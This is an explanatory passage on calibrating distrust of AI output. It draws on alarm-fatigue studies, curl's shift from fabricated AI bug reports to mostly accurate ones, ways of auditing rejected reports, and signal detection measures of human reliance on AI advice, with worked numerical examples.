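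Alarms also affect what people do when nothing is sounding. Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* distinguishes *compliance*, which is acting when an alarm sounds, from *reliance*, which is taking no precautions while it is silent. An earlier experiment by Meyer, *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), had suggested the distinction. Ideally, false alarms would reduce compliance without affecting reliance, and missed emergencies would do the reverse.

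Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that people don't fully separate compliance from reliance. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge for failures, which occurred in half the trials. One group had no alarm and another had a perfect one. In a third group, the alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. In the fourth, it gave no false alarms but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The researchers told the students which kind of error to expect.

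Students whose alarm gave false alerts took 1.69 seconds to respond to a true one, compared with 0.41 seconds for those with the perfect alarm. Students with no alarm noticed failures in 0.91 seconds. The false-alert group still accepted 35% of the false alarms and were worse than the students with no alarm at telling failures from normal readings. They also tracked the target poorly while the alarm was silent, apparently because they kept checking the gauge, although this alarm never missed a failure. Misses did less damage than false alerts, because students whose alarm missed failures watched the gauge more, as they should have, but still responded to its alarms in 0.37 seconds.

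The groups had only eight students each, and later evidence from real workplaces is more encouraging. *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) examined 497 alerts warning controllers that aircraft might come too close. Although 47% were false, controllers at facilities with more false alerts did not ignore more true ones or respond to them more slowly. They often acted before the alert sounded, so they evidently had other information. A software maintainer can also check the code instead of trusting the report, but that may take hours.

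As with the Fort Sill detector, it helps if people know why an alarm was false. *False Alarm and Near Miss Considerations* (Mackie, 2023), a briefing on public warnings, notes that a single false alarm usually doesn't reduce later responses if the public understands the cause. Repeated false alarms do more harm, though explaining them can make people more willing to accept them.

### How curl's reports went from bad to good

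The software project curl has one of the best-documented streams of AI reports. It makes a program and code library that transfer data over the internet, and its founder, Daniel Stenberg, estimates that they have up to 30 billion installations. From 2019 the project ran a bug bounty, which paid outsiders for reporting real security flaws. Rewards ranged from $500 for a minor flaw to $10,000 for a critical one (Brockmeier, 2026, *Open source security in spite of AI*).

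Posting as bagder, Stenberg counted 520 reports in the bounty's first six years. The curl team had confirmed 78 of them (15%) as vulnerabilities, meaning flaws an attacker could exploit. He later gave a similar rate, one in six, for the period before the flood of AI-written reports.

Stenberg wrote in *Death by a thousand slops* that, as of early July 2025, only about 5% of that year's reports had turned out to be genuine. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* gives his estimate for the full year as under 5%. One report from that May described an attack on curl's handling of HTTP/3, a web protocol. It included a demonstration and output from a debugger, a tool that shows what a program is doing as it runs. But the function named in the report did not exist in curl, and the debugger output was fake. Stenberg said he had wasted far too much time on it.

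He tried to filter reports by origin. A form asking whether the reporter had used AI worked for three or four reports, until people stopped admitting it. Banned users could open new accounts. Public shaming helped somewhat, but not enough. As *The end of the curl bug-bounty* announced, the program closed on 31 January 2026, after 87 confirmed vulnerabilities and more than $100,000 in rewards.

A perfect filter for AI-written junk would have only slightly raised the share of reports that described real vulnerabilities. Stenberg estimated in July 2025 that such junk made up about 20% of submissions. If none of those reports were valid, removing them would have raised the share from 5% to about 6%. He also suspected that AI had produced some of the other bad reports, but he couldn't tell which.

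A general ban on AI would also have kept out good reports. In August 2025, Google's Big Sleep team, which uses an AI agent to look for vulnerabilities, reported a real one in curl. The next month Joshua Rogers, a security researcher, sent a list of more than 200 possible problems, found mostly with an AI tool called ZeroPath. The curl team made about 50 fixes as a result.

*High-Quality Chaos* (2026) reports that by April 2026 the team was again confirming 15% to 16% of reports as vulnerabilities, about the same rate as before the flood. Reports were arriving roughly twice as fast as in 2025, and nearly all showed signs of AI use. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who helps maintain the Linux kernel, described a similar change in a remark that Willison (2026) quoted that month. He said the kernel had been getting obviously wrong AI reports until "something happened a month ago, and the world switched",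 and the reports became good.

Better AI tools are the most likely explanation. Ending the bounty removed a reason to send junk, but in early February Stenberg said the first data showed little effect. In an informal poll he ran, people from projects including Firefox, Python and Django also reported more and better submissions, and the end of curl's bounty can't explain a change in all of them.

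The confirmed share alone hides part of the improvement, because a report that is not a vulnerability can still describe a real bug.

| Reports to curl | Confirmed vulnerabilities | Other real bugs | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| First six years of the bounty (bagder) | 15% | 20% | 65% |
| 2026, approximate (*High-Quality Chaos* and *curl on OSS-Scanner*) | 15% to 16% | 43% | 41% to 42% |

The second row is only a rough guide because it combines figures from two of Stenberg's posts (the later one is *curl on OSS-Scanner*, November 2026). Still, the share of reports that pointed to some real problem seems to have risen from about a third to more than half. Someone who assumed every unconfirmed report was fabricated would be wrong about many of them.

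In the autumn of 2026, Stenberg wrote in *ignore the slop* that a "sizeable portion of users" still believed curl was receiving many made-up reports. Such reports had been common in 2025 but had practically disappeared since spring 2026. All of the hundreds of reports from the previous few months involved AI to some extent, and they were typically accurate, though much too long. Some of these users also urged him to ignore AI reports on ethical grounds. He replied that people can object to AI, but that ignoring a proven vulnerability because an AI found it leaves users exposed.

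### Errors that remain

AI systems still often misjudge how serious a problem is. In May 2026 curl received a scan of its code by Mythos, an Anthropic model at first released only to selected organisations. The scan listed five "confirmed security vulnerabilities". After several hours of work, the curl team agreed with only one, a minor vulnerability. Of the other four, three described behavior that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. The scan also listed about twenty bugs that it did not class as vulnerabilities, and Stenberg found barely any false positives among them.

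Anthropic's OSS Scanner, a service that searches open-source code for vulnerabilities, produced a similar result in November. It reported 45 vulnerabilities in curl. The curl team confirmed 5 and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs, partly because the project had recently become stricter about what counts as a minor vulnerability. Three of the other four were not bugs, and the fix proposed for the fourth would have created the vulnerability it described. Maintainers who receive reports like these have good reason to believe that there is a problem, to doubt that it is a vulnerability, and to review any suggested fix before using it.

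Other projects were still getting baseless reports. In *Vibe Security Researchers* (June 2026), the maintainer of Little CMS, an open-source color management library, described setting a trap. The maintainer had added the comment "This can potentially be an overflow" to code that looked vulnerable but was safe, because another part of the program had already checked the data. Within days, people were reporting the imaginary flaw as a serious vulnerability, with no analysis and no steps to reproduce it.

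The trap probably worked because AI tools rely heavily on comments. Stenberg noticed in 2025 that this helped ZeroPath find mismatches between comments and code, but could also mislead it when a comment was wrong. We can't calculate an error rate from this case, because the Little CMS post doesn't give the number of false reports or their share of all reports, and a planted comment attracts reports from the people least likely to check them. But the case shows that not every project shared curl's experience in 2026.

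A scan that finds nothing also calls for caution. Like a failed search for a reference, it is good evidence only if it would probably have found the flaw. The Mythos report on curl, based on a scan in May, listed no memory-safety vulnerabilities, which are flaws in how a program uses the computer's memory. On 15 September a researcher at Anthropic found one using OSS Scanner. The curl team rated it high severity, the first flaw to get that rating since October 2023, because a malicious server could in rare circumstances use it to run its own code on the user's machine. The May scan missed this flaw, unless it was introduced later.

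### What it costs to find one real flaw

Christopher Robinson, chief technology officer of the Open Source Security Foundation, told Axios that reviewing a report might take a maintainer two to eight hours. If 5% of reports are real, a team has to review 20 on average to find one real flaw, which takes 40 to 160 hours. If 15% are real, it has to review about 7, which takes roughly 13 to 53 hours.

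Stenberg's own figures for 2025 give a wider range. Three or four people spent half an hour to three hours each on every report, or 1.5 to 12 hours in total. Finding one real flaw would then take 30 to 240 hours at the 5% rate and 10 to 80 hours at the 15% rate.

A team's review work can grow even as the reports become more accurate. If the number of reports doubles and the share that are real triples, the team finds six times as many flaws but spends twice as many hours reviewing. By May 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day. At two to eight hours each, seven reports a week take 14 to 56 hours, and the team still has to fix the flaws it confirms. In *The pressure*, Stenberg wrote that he was spending almost all his days on security reports and that his wife had voiced concern about his hours for the first time.

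As with a single doubtful answer, a team should keep reading the reports if missing a real flaw would do more harm than spending the hours it takes to find one. Spending 160 hours to prevent a serious attack is worthwhile for software with billions of installations, but it may be too much for a hobby project with fifty users, especially if nearly all the reported flaws are trivial.

### Turning reports away because an AI wrote them

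Refusing AI-written reports makes sense only if they are much less likely to be valid than other reports. Suppose a project receives 60 AI-written reports, of which 1 is valid, and 40 others, of which 6 are valid. If each report takes eight hours to review, finding the one flaw in the AI-written group takes 480 hours, while the other group takes about 53 hours per flaw. A team with 320 hours available should spend them on the other group.

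For this to work, the team must also be able to tell the groups apart. Stenberg told an audience in February 2026 that he could recognize AI reports because they were too polite, in perfect English and full of three-item lists. These traits suggest that AI wrote a report, but they help identify false reports only while AI-written reports are worse than the rest. Once nearly every report has them, as at curl later that year, they barely help separate valid reports from invalid ones, and a rule against AI would reject nearly all the real flaws.

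A sender's record can be a better guide. If someone has sent three reports about nonexistent functions, a team has good reason to put their next one at the back of the queue, and to put reports from someone with several confirmed findings at the front. But most of curl's reports come from first-time senders, so this often doesn't help.

A project can also refuse reports without judging whether they are true. Axios reports that Scott Shambaugh, who maintains the plotting library Matplotlib, rejected an AI agent's submission because the project did not accept submissions from agents. In July 2026, curl's maintainers stopped accepting any vulnerability reports for a month so they could rest. Such rules can be reasonable for a team with too little time, though real flaws may go unfixed for longer. A team that refuses a report unread should tell the sender that nobody reviewed it, because calling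 the report invented would be an accusation without evidence.

### Asking for a demonstration

A project can instead require every report to include a reproducer, a script or small program that triggers the flaw. The maintainer runs it and sees whether the problem occurs, so it matters much less whether a person or an AI wrote the report. The requirement also shifts work to the sender, but it adds little for honest reporters. Stenberg notes that writing a reproducer used to be a difficult part of reporting a flaw but now takes "just a prompt or two".

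Suppose 5 of 100 reports are real and a full review takes five hours. Reviewing them all takes 500 hours, or 100 hours for each real flaw. Now suppose the project requires each report to include a reproducer, which takes 15 minutes to run, and that the reproducers work for 4 of the 5 real reports and 6 of the 95 others. Running all 100 takes 25 hours, and fully reviewing the 10 reports whose reproducers work takes another 50. The team finds four flaws in 75 hours, or about 19 hours for each, but misses the fifth.

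Because a sender can fake the output, as the HTTP/3 report shows, the maintainer has to run the reproducer, preferably on an isolated machine. A successful run proves only that the behavior occurs. OSS Scanner's findings came with reproducers, and 41 of the 45 identified real problems, but only 5 were vulnerabilities. The maintainer still has to judge whether an attacker could use the behavior and whether the documentation already warns about it.

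A failed run is weaker evidence, because AI tools can examine code for systems and configurations that a maintainer can't run, and some flaws appear only there. If the reproducer needs hardware the team doesn't have, the team should label the report "not reproduced" and can ask the sender for more details before closing it.

### Auditing the rejected reports

Any filter will reject some valid reports. The team can estimate how many by fully reviewing a random sample of the dismissed reports. If a sample of 59 contains no valid reports, the team can be 95% confident that fewer than 5% of all dismissed reports are valid. If the share were 5%, the chance of finding none in 59 would be 0.95⁵⁹, or just under 5%.

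| Random dismissed reports reviewed, none valid | Valid share is below (95% confidence) | Hours needed at 2 to 8 per report |
|---|---|---|
| 19 | 15% | 38 to 152 |
| 29 | 10% | 58 to 232 |
| 59 | 5% | 118 to 472 |
| 299 | 1% | 598 to 2,392 |

A ceiling of 5% may not be reassuring, because if a project has dismissed 300 reports, almost 15 of them could still be valid. A team that maintains critical software might want a lower ceiling, although the last row shows how much work that takes.

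A good filter can also fail the audit by bad luck. If only 1% of dismissed reports are valid, a sample of 59 will contain at least one valid report about 45% of the time. To allow for this, a team can decide beforehand to review 93 reports and pass the filter if at most one is valid, which supports the same 5% ceiling. It shouldn't start with 59 and add more only after finding a valid report, because that gives a bad filter a second chance to pass.

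As with a log of checked answers, the sample has to be random. The team should also decide in advance whether "valid" means a vulnerability or any real bug. At curl, where 43% of reports in 2026 described ordinary bugs, the two definitions would give very different results. The team should preferably mix previously dismissed reports with new ones so that reviewers don't know which are which. If a full review recognises only 80% of valid reports, finding none among 59 supports a ceiling of about 6% on the share of valid reports, rather than 5%.

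An audit describes only the period its reports come from. If curl had audited its rejected reports in January 2026, even an accurate result could have been a poor guide by April, when the share of incoming reports that were real had roughly tripled. The team should therefore draw a new sample when a major AI model or scanning tool comes out, and when the project changes its rewards or its definition of a vulnerability.

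Small projects may not receive enough reports to repeat the full audit each time. A team that dismisses six reports a week needs about ten weeks to collect 59, and by then the models may have changed again. But a smaller sample is enough to notice a change as large as the one at curl. If 15% of dismissed reports are now valid, a random sample of 19 will include at least one valid report about 95% of the time. The team could collect 19 in a little over three weeks.

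## Measuring distrust and improving it

To find out whether they distrust an AI system the right amount, people have to count both the true answers they reject and the false ones they accept. A team that audited only its rejections could pass by rejecting nothing. People also need both counts to judge a warning label, a source link or any other aid, because many aids reduce one kind of mistake by increasing the other.

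### Counting both mistakes

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two measures, both of which require people to answer a question before they see the AI's answer. *Relative AI reliance* is how often people switch to the AI's answer when their first answer was wrong and the AI's was right. *Relative self-reliance* is how often they keep their first answer when it was right and the AI's was wrong.

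Suppose a student answers 100 questions and then sees a chatbot's answers. In 30 cases the student was wrong and the chatbot right, and the student switched 21 times, so relative AI reliance is 70%. In 10 cases the student was right and the chatbot wrong, and the student kept the right answer 6 times, so relative self-reliance is 60%. In these cases, the student rejected 30% of the chatbot's right answers and accepted 40% of its wrong ones.

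The student's first answer matters because people and AI systems often make the same mistake. If the student's final answer matches the chatbot's wrong one, the chatbot may have misled the student, or the student may have been wrong all along.

Asking people how much they trust a system is a poor substitute for counting how often they rely on it. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants' ratings of their own reliance accounted for only about 18% of the variation in how often they followed the AI's advice.

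Nobody should expect to score 100% on both measures. If an AI system's errors follow no pattern, a person can't pick them out, and the best policy is to always follow either the system or the person, whichever is right more often. Judging case by case helps only when the errors have something in common that a person can learn to notice.

### Putting numbers on skill and suspicion

Signal detection theory separates discrimination from the threshold of suspicion. It assumes that each answer seems doubtful to the reader to some degree, and that the doubtfulness of true answers follows a bell curve. The doubtfulness of false answers follows a second bell curve, which has a higher average but overlaps the first. Discrimination, written *d*′, is the distance between the centers of the two curves in standard deviations. The threshold is the level of doubtfulness above which the reader rejects an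 answer.

The formula is *d*′ = *z*(share of false answers rejected) − *z*(share of true answers rejected), where *z* turns a share into a position on the bell curve. Most spreadsheets calculate *z* with NORM.S.INV. A reader who can't tell true answers from false ones has a *d*′ of zero.

In an invented example, a person judges 100 false answers and 100 true ones, reads a warning about hallucinations, and then judges another 200.

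| | Before the warning | After the warning |
|---|---|---|
| False answers rejected | 80 of 100 | 90 of 100 |
| True answers rejected | 40 of 100 | 60 of 100 |
| *d*′ | 1.09 | 1.03 |
| Threshold, compared with the average true answer | 0.25 above | 0.25 below |

Chance could easily produce this difference in *d*′ with this many answers, so the warning changed the person's threshold and left their skill about the same. With the new threshold and exactly the same skill, the person would have rejected 91 false answers, one more than in the table.

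Other summaries of the same results can mislead. A study that tested only false answers would report that their rejection rate improved from 80% to 90%. The gap between the rejection rates for false and true answers shrinks from 40 percentage points to 30, which looks like a loss of skill, but the ratio of accepted true answers to accepted false ones rises from 3:1 to 4:1, which looks like a gain.

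The warning does more harm when the system is rarely wrong. If 95 of 100 answers are true, the warning raises the number of true answers this person rejects from 38 to 57, but the number of false answers they catch rises only from 4 to an average of 4.5.

Few studies of AI advice report *d*′. Of the 18 studies listed in Blanchard and colleagues' review, only one, by Pak and colleagues, has signal detection measures as its outcome. But anyone can calculate a rough *d*′ from a study that reports both rates. The values below come from results pooled across many people, so they are useful for comparing groups within a study but not for comparing studies.

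### Trusting too much, or trusting the wrong answers

People working with an AI system sometimes do worse than the system would alone, which suggests that they trust it too little. But in some studies that find this, most of the lost accuracy comes from accepting wrong advice, which suggests too much trust. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) address this contradiction in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* by calculating how much each failing reduces performance.

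Suppose a person and an AI system disagree on 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 60 and the person on 40. Always following the AI would give 60 right answers, and always knowing whom to believe would give 100. The person follows the AI 70 times, 45 times when it is right and 25 times when it is wrong. The person also keeps their own correct answer on the other 15 questions the AI got wrong, for a total of 60 right answers.

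This person follows the AI ten times too often. Someone who also followed it 70 times, but in the best cases, would get 90 answers right. Following the AI too often therefore loses 10 right answers, and following it in the wrong cases loses another 30. Guo and colleagues call these the *reliance loss* and the *discrimination loss*. They divide each by the most right answers that good judgement could have added to the better of two policies, always following the AI or never following it. Here that is 40 answers, so the losses are 25% and 75%.

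In a real study the best possible score is usually below 100, because the available information doesn't settle every case. Guo and colleagues estimated the best possible score for three earlier experiments. In one, by Bansal and colleagues, people answered law school admission questions with help from an AI about as accurate as they were. They followed the AI more often than was ideal, but nearly all of the gap between their score and the best possible one came from accepting its advice on the wrong questions. Persuading them to trust it less would have barely raised their score.

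In a second experiment, Lai and Tan asked people to spot fake hotel reviews. Telling participants how accurate the AI was produced a smaller discrimination loss than highlighting the words behind its verdict, but a similar reliance loss. However, the AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal judge would barely have improved on always following it. Before training people to judge a system's answers, it is therefore worth checking how often they are right when they disagree with it.

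### Explanations and sources

An aid can help people tell right answers from wrong ones only if it differs between the two, or leads people to something that does. A label that appears on every answer can at most prompt people to look more carefully.

Such aids have a mixed record. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments that measured reliance objectively. Seven showed positive effects on appropriate reliance, five showed negative effects and six showed no explicit effect. Twenty of the 22 tested novices, so the results may not carry over to specialists.

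Explanations tend to make people accept more answers, both true and false. The 2025 experiment by Kim and colleagues, which used surprising facts, varied whether an answer came with an explanation, links to sources, or both.

| What came with the answer | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 33% | 78% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 22% | 83% | −0.17 |
| Links | 27% | 68% | 0.15 |
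| Explanation and links | 20% | 77% | 0.10 |

The values of *d*′ start below zero because most people's expectations about these questions were wrong. With an explanation, participants rejected fewer right answers but accepted more wrong ones, and the small rise in *d*′ could be due to chance. With links alone, they made fewer mistakes of both kinds.

The links in this experiment led to real and relevant pages, which chatbots' links don't always do. Participants who clicked on a link did better than those who didn't, though they may also have been more careful to begin with. Of those who clicked on a link beside a wrong answer, 63% still gave that answer. Links can also make people trust an answer more than they should, as the citations in the trial with 46 physicians apparently did.

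Twenty-nine participants said they had given a different answer from the AI's because its response had no sources. But the researchers had removed links from both right and wrong answers, so a missing link was not evidence of an error.

The best choice of aid also depends on the AI's accuracy. With links alone, people accepted fewer wrong answers than with links and an explanation, but also fewer right ones. At the rates in the table, adding the explanation leads to more correct final answers if the AI is right more than about 57% of the time. The AI in this experiment was right half the time, far less often than current systems are on most ordinary questions.

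Other studies of explanations found similar results. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), people who got explanations with examples accepted right advice more often than people whose explanations only listed the features behind the AI's decision. But they rejected wrong advice less often than people who got no explanation. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode 40.0% of wrong advice without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Explanations still raised the overall rate of appropriate reliance by two to four percentage points. That overall rate can rise simply because people accept more advice from a system that is usually right, so it is hard to interpret without the separate rates for accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice.

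### Disclaimers, highlighting and withheld answers

*To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024) compared three aids designed to make people more careful. Each of 400 online workers answered two logic questions from a law school admission test and estimated the number of objects in two pictures. They answered alone first, then again after seeing advice from GPT-4o that was wrong about half the time. They earned a small bonus for correct answers.

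One group saw plain advice. The second saw the same advice with a reminder to verify it. The third saw advice with colored highlighting on words to which the model had given a low probability. The fourth saw reasoning that implied an answer without stating it. For the pictures, the table counts advice as accepted if people moved their estimate more than halfway towards it, and as right if it was closer to the truth than their own estimate.

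| Form of advice | Logic: right rejected | Logic: wrong accepted | Logic: *d*′ | Pictures: right rejected | Pictures: wrong accepted | Pictures: *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 34% | 56% | 0.26 | 20% | 61% | 0.56 |
| Reminder to verify | 29% | 44% | 0.70 | 26% | 53% | 0.57 |
| Highlighted words | 48% | 38% | 0.36 | 20% | 58% | 0.64 |
| Implied answer | 42% | 37% | 0.53 | 55% | 45% | 0.00 |

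All three aids made people less likely to accept wrong advice. On the logic questions, though, highlighting and implied answers also seem to have made people reject more correct advice. On the pictures, people who had to work out the implied answer followed correct and wrong advice equally often. Many probably ignored it because the extra arithmetic was too much trouble.

Highlighting may have done little to improve discrimination because a low probability doesn't always mean that a statement is doubtful. A model also gives a word a low probability when it could have phrased the same point in several ways.

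The reminder was the exception on the logic questions, where people who saw it made fewer mistakes of both kinds. It was the only aid to raise the researchers' main measure, the ratio of accepted right advice to accepted wrong advice, by more than chance would easily explain. But they tested that ratio 12 times across aids and tasks, so one such result could still be luck. On the pictures, the reminder made people more suspicious without helping them tell right advice from wrong.

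These figures also overstate the harm from wrong advice. Participants got only 36% of the logic questions right on their own, and Bo and colleagues counted switching from one wrong answer to another as accepting wrong advice, even though it leaves the person no worse off.

People's confidence did not indicate who had judged the advice well. On the logic questions, their confidence rose more after a wrong decision about the advice than after a right one.

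### Hedges

A chatbot can also express doubt in its own words. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *I'm Not Sure, But*, gave 404 people eight difficult yes-or-no medical questions and let them use any resources. One group had no AI, and the others saw a search assistant's answers, half of which were wrong. For two of these groups, half the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but...") or impersonal ("It's not clear, but..."). The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so hedged answers were no more likely to be wrong than the others.

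| Group and type of answer | Right answers rejected | Wrong answers accepted | *d*′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 12% | 67% | 0.76 |
| First-person group, answers without a hedge | 8% | 56% | 1.26 |
| First-person group, answers with a hedge | 11% | 48% | 1.29 |
| Impersonal group, answers without a hedge | 5% | 67% | 1.18 |
| Impersonal group, answers with a hedge | 17% | 52% | 0.91 |

Within the first-person group, a hedge made people slightly more suspicious of that answer but no better at judging it, as one would expect from hedges placed at random. An impersonal hedge also raised suspicion, with a larger loss of right answers.

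The comparison between groups is more encouraging. People who saw some first-person hedges judged even the unhedged answers more accurately than people who saw none. The occasional hedges may have reminded them to check. They reported searching the internet more often (27% of the time against 19%), but that difference could be due to chance. The rates also come from separate statistical models and an exploratory analysis, so the comparison is rough. The evidence is firmer that the first-person group gave more correct answers overall, 73% compared with 64% for the group without hedges.

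The people without AI did at least as well, answering 74% of the questions correctly. They searched the internet for 93% of the questions, while those with an assistant that never hedged did so for 19%. At the rates Kim and colleagues measured, that assistant would start to improve people's accuracy once it was right about three quarters of the time. First-person hedges also made people less willing to use the system again.

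Hedges should work better when they depend on how likely the model is to be right. In the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, matching the wording of explanations to the model's internal confidence narrowed the gap between people's confidence and the model's accuracy. According to Blanchard and colleagues, this matching also made people better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Participants gave only probability estimates, so the result doesn't directly measure how often they made either of the two mistakes.

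### Pushing each user in the other direction

Most of these aids treat all users alike, although some users trust the system too much and others too little. Srinivasan and Thomason tested an assistant that adapts to the user's latest trust rating, from 0 to 10. When the rating was 4 or lower, the assistant added an explanation supporting its next answer. When it was 9 or 10, the assistant added reasons its answer might be wrong.

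In one test, 60 people answered school science questions with help from a small language model, half of them with the adaptive version. When trust was low, adaptation cut the share of right answers that people rejected from 65% to 44%, and when trust was high, it cut the share of wrong answers they accepted from 56% to 42%. Across both situations, the share of correct final decisions rose from 58% to 68%. Always showing the supporting explanation worked less well, and in the study with doctors it lowered accuracy.

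Adaptation may have moved people's thresholds without improving their skill. In the invented warning example, the two error rates add up to 60% before the warning and 70% after it, although *d*′ hardly changes. Undoing the warning would reduce the total without improving the person's skill. Moving users with extreme levels of trust back towards the middle could reduce their errors in the same way.

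Forcing people to pause for ten seconds when their trust was high reduced their acceptance of wrong answers, but slowing them with an "AI is thinking" message when their trust was low had little effect.

The method depends on these ratings, which ordinary chatbots don't have. When Srinivasan and Thomason tried to infer trust from the history of answers, their best estimate correlated only about 0.5 with the trust users reported. But users can apply the idea without special software by asking a chatbot for the best case against its answer when they feel sure of it, or the best case in favor when they are inclined to dismiss it.

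### Choosing an aid

Aids are most likely to help people tell true answers from false ones when they are connected to actual errors. These include links to real sources, wording that matches the model's confidence, and descriptions of where a system tends to fail. Explanations and examples mostly lower suspicion, while highlighted words, withheld answers, and hedges that appear at random mostly raise it. A reminder to verify sometimes helps people tell true from false and sometimes only makes them more suspicious, which fits the mixed results for general warnings.

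An aid that only makes people more or less suspicious of AI answers can still help someone who is too suspicious or too trusting. People need to know how often they reject true answers and how often they accept fabricated ones to tell whether they have either problem.

### A log for measuring yourself

The log of checked answers described earlier measures the system's error rate. With a few more entries, it can measure the user as well.

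| When | What to record |
|---|---|
| Before reading the AI's answer | The date, the model, the kind of question, and your own answer or "none" |
| After reading it | Whether it looks doubtful, whether you would use it, and the reason for any rejection, such as "made up", "conflicts with what I know" or "can't confirm" |
| After a random draw | Whether you checked it, where, and whether it proved true, false or unsettled |

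As with the earlier log, answers should be chosen for checking at random, for example by rolling a die, but here only after the user has decided whether to accept or reject the answer. The checks need to cover both accepted and rejected answers so that the user can find errors they believed and true answers they dismissed as fabrications. The log should record doubt and use separately because, as Blanchard and colleagues stress, people can doubt an answer and still rely on it.

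Suppose a report writer has checked 200 answers this way, 180 true and 20 false. The writer rejected 27 of the true answers (15%) and 10 of the false ones (50%), so *d*′ is about 1.04. The recorded reason for rejecting 9 of the 27 true answers was "made up", so the writer wrongly called 5% of all the true answers fabrications. The experiments on AI advice don't provide this figure.

The writer can check whether the threshold is in the right place by adding up the losses. In the earlier example, using a false figure lost the writer 200 minutes and dropping a true one lost 50. The table shows what the writer would lose over these 200 answers at different thresholds, with the same skill and no further checks possible.

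| True answers rejected (of 180) | False answers rejected (of 20) | Minutes lost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 4,000 |
| 9 | 5.4 | 3,360 |
| 18 | 8.1 | 3,290 |
| 27 (the writer's log) | 10 | 3,350 |
| 54 | 13.9 | 3,920 |

This writer distrusts the AI about the right amount. Slightly less suspicion would save an hour over 200 answers, while rejecting twice as many true answers would lose more than nine hours. Better discrimination between true and false answers would save far more time. If *d*′ doubled and the writer still rejected 27 true answers, they would catch 17 of the false ones and lose only 1,950 minutes.

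The estimate of skill is rough because it is based on only 20 false answers. The true *d*′ could be anywhere from about 0.4 to 1.6. If one of the rates is 0% or 100%, the formula gives no result, and the usual fix is to add half an answer to the number rejected and one to the total.

A good system makes so few errors that a team may need months to collect enough of them in an ordinary log. A prepared test can measure skill faster. One member collects 50 verified answers, writes false versions of another 50, and mixes the two sets for colleagues to judge without looking anything up. This measures each colleague's *d*′ to within about 0.5. People who expect many fakes will probably reject more answers than they do at work, so the threshold should still come from the ordinary log.

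The team can use the same log to test an aid. They can decide at random each week whether to switch it on, then compare the two rates and *d*′ for the weeks with and without it.

A team should calculate these figures for each member before combining them. Suppose one reviewer rejects 5% of true answers and 20% of false ones, and another rejects 60% and 90%. Their values of *d*′ are 0.80 and 1.03. If they judge equal numbers of answers, their pooled rates are 32.5% and 55%, which look moderate but give a *d*′ of only 0.58. Based on the pooled figures, both reviewers would seem to need training in spotting errors, but they might improve faster if the first doubted more and the second doubted less.
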